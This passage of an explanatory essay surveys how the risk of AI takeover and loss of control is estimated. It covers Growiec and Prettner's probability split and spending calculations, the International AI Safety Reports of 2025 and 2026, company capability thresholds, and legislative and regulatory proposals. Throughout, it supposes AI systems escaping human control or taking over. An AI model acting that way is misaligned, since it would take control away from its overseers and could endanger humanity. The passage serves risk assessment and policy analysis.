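These limits apply to the risk if AI takes over, whereas most forecasts are of the overall risk. For illustration, Growiec and Prettner split the superforecasters' 0.38% forecast into a 2% chance that AI arrives and takes over and a 19% chance that it causes extinction if it does. Someone could therefore give a very low overall forecast and still strongly oppose letting AI take over.

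Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay to remove the risk. With γ at 1, removing a 10% risk of immediate extinction is worth 87% of the world's consumption every year. By the same formula, removing a 1% risk is worth 19% and removing a 0.1% risk is worth 2%. They put actual spending on AI safety at close to zero per cent of world output, so the conclusion that the world should spend more would hold even if the risk were a hundred times smaller, provided the money would remove it. But the right amount to spend would change substantially if the risk were even ten times smaller, and it also depends on how much danger an extra billion dollars of research would remove, which the model doesn't estimate.

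### Official reports and company thresholds

After a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, governments set up a series of scientific reports on AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), describes experts' views on loss of control in words rather than probabilities. Some experts think it implausible, some think it likely, and others see a "modest-likelihood risk" that deserves attention because of its severity. One reader could take "modest" to mean 0.4% and another could take it to mean 10%.

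The executive summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* again gives no probability for loss of control. It says current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant areas. Experts still disagree widely about the likelihood, according to the report as summarized in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*. The report does include forecasts of AI capabilities, developed with the Forecasting Research Institute. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of capability milestones are more useful than forecasts of extinction because people can check them.

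Leaving out numerical estimates avoids false precision but makes disagreements harder to see. Numbers can also confuse people. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put p(doom) at only 15%, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider about a thousand times too high to count as optimistic.

The capability thresholds that AI companies set don't require a probability of harm either. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and several released models with extra safeguards because, after testing, they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In Lohn's terms, these companies acted on Plausibility. A company can apply such a rule without estimating how many people would attempt an attack, but it still has to decide how much doubt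 to accept, because "couldn't rule out" might describe a 2% chance of meaningful help or a 50% chance.

Some governments want more explicit assessments. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) does not estimate the likelihood of loss of control, but it describes a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal that would require the US Department of Energy to do so. The European Union's code of practice requires companies to assess and reduce the risk. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) argues that regulation "cannot solely rest on probabilistic risk assessment" while theories of how such an accident would happen remain underdeveloped. It advises officials to treat its findings as a baseline for monitoring rather than an upper limit on the danger. It also advises them to monitor the capabilities that loss of control would require, especially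 as AI systems act more independently.
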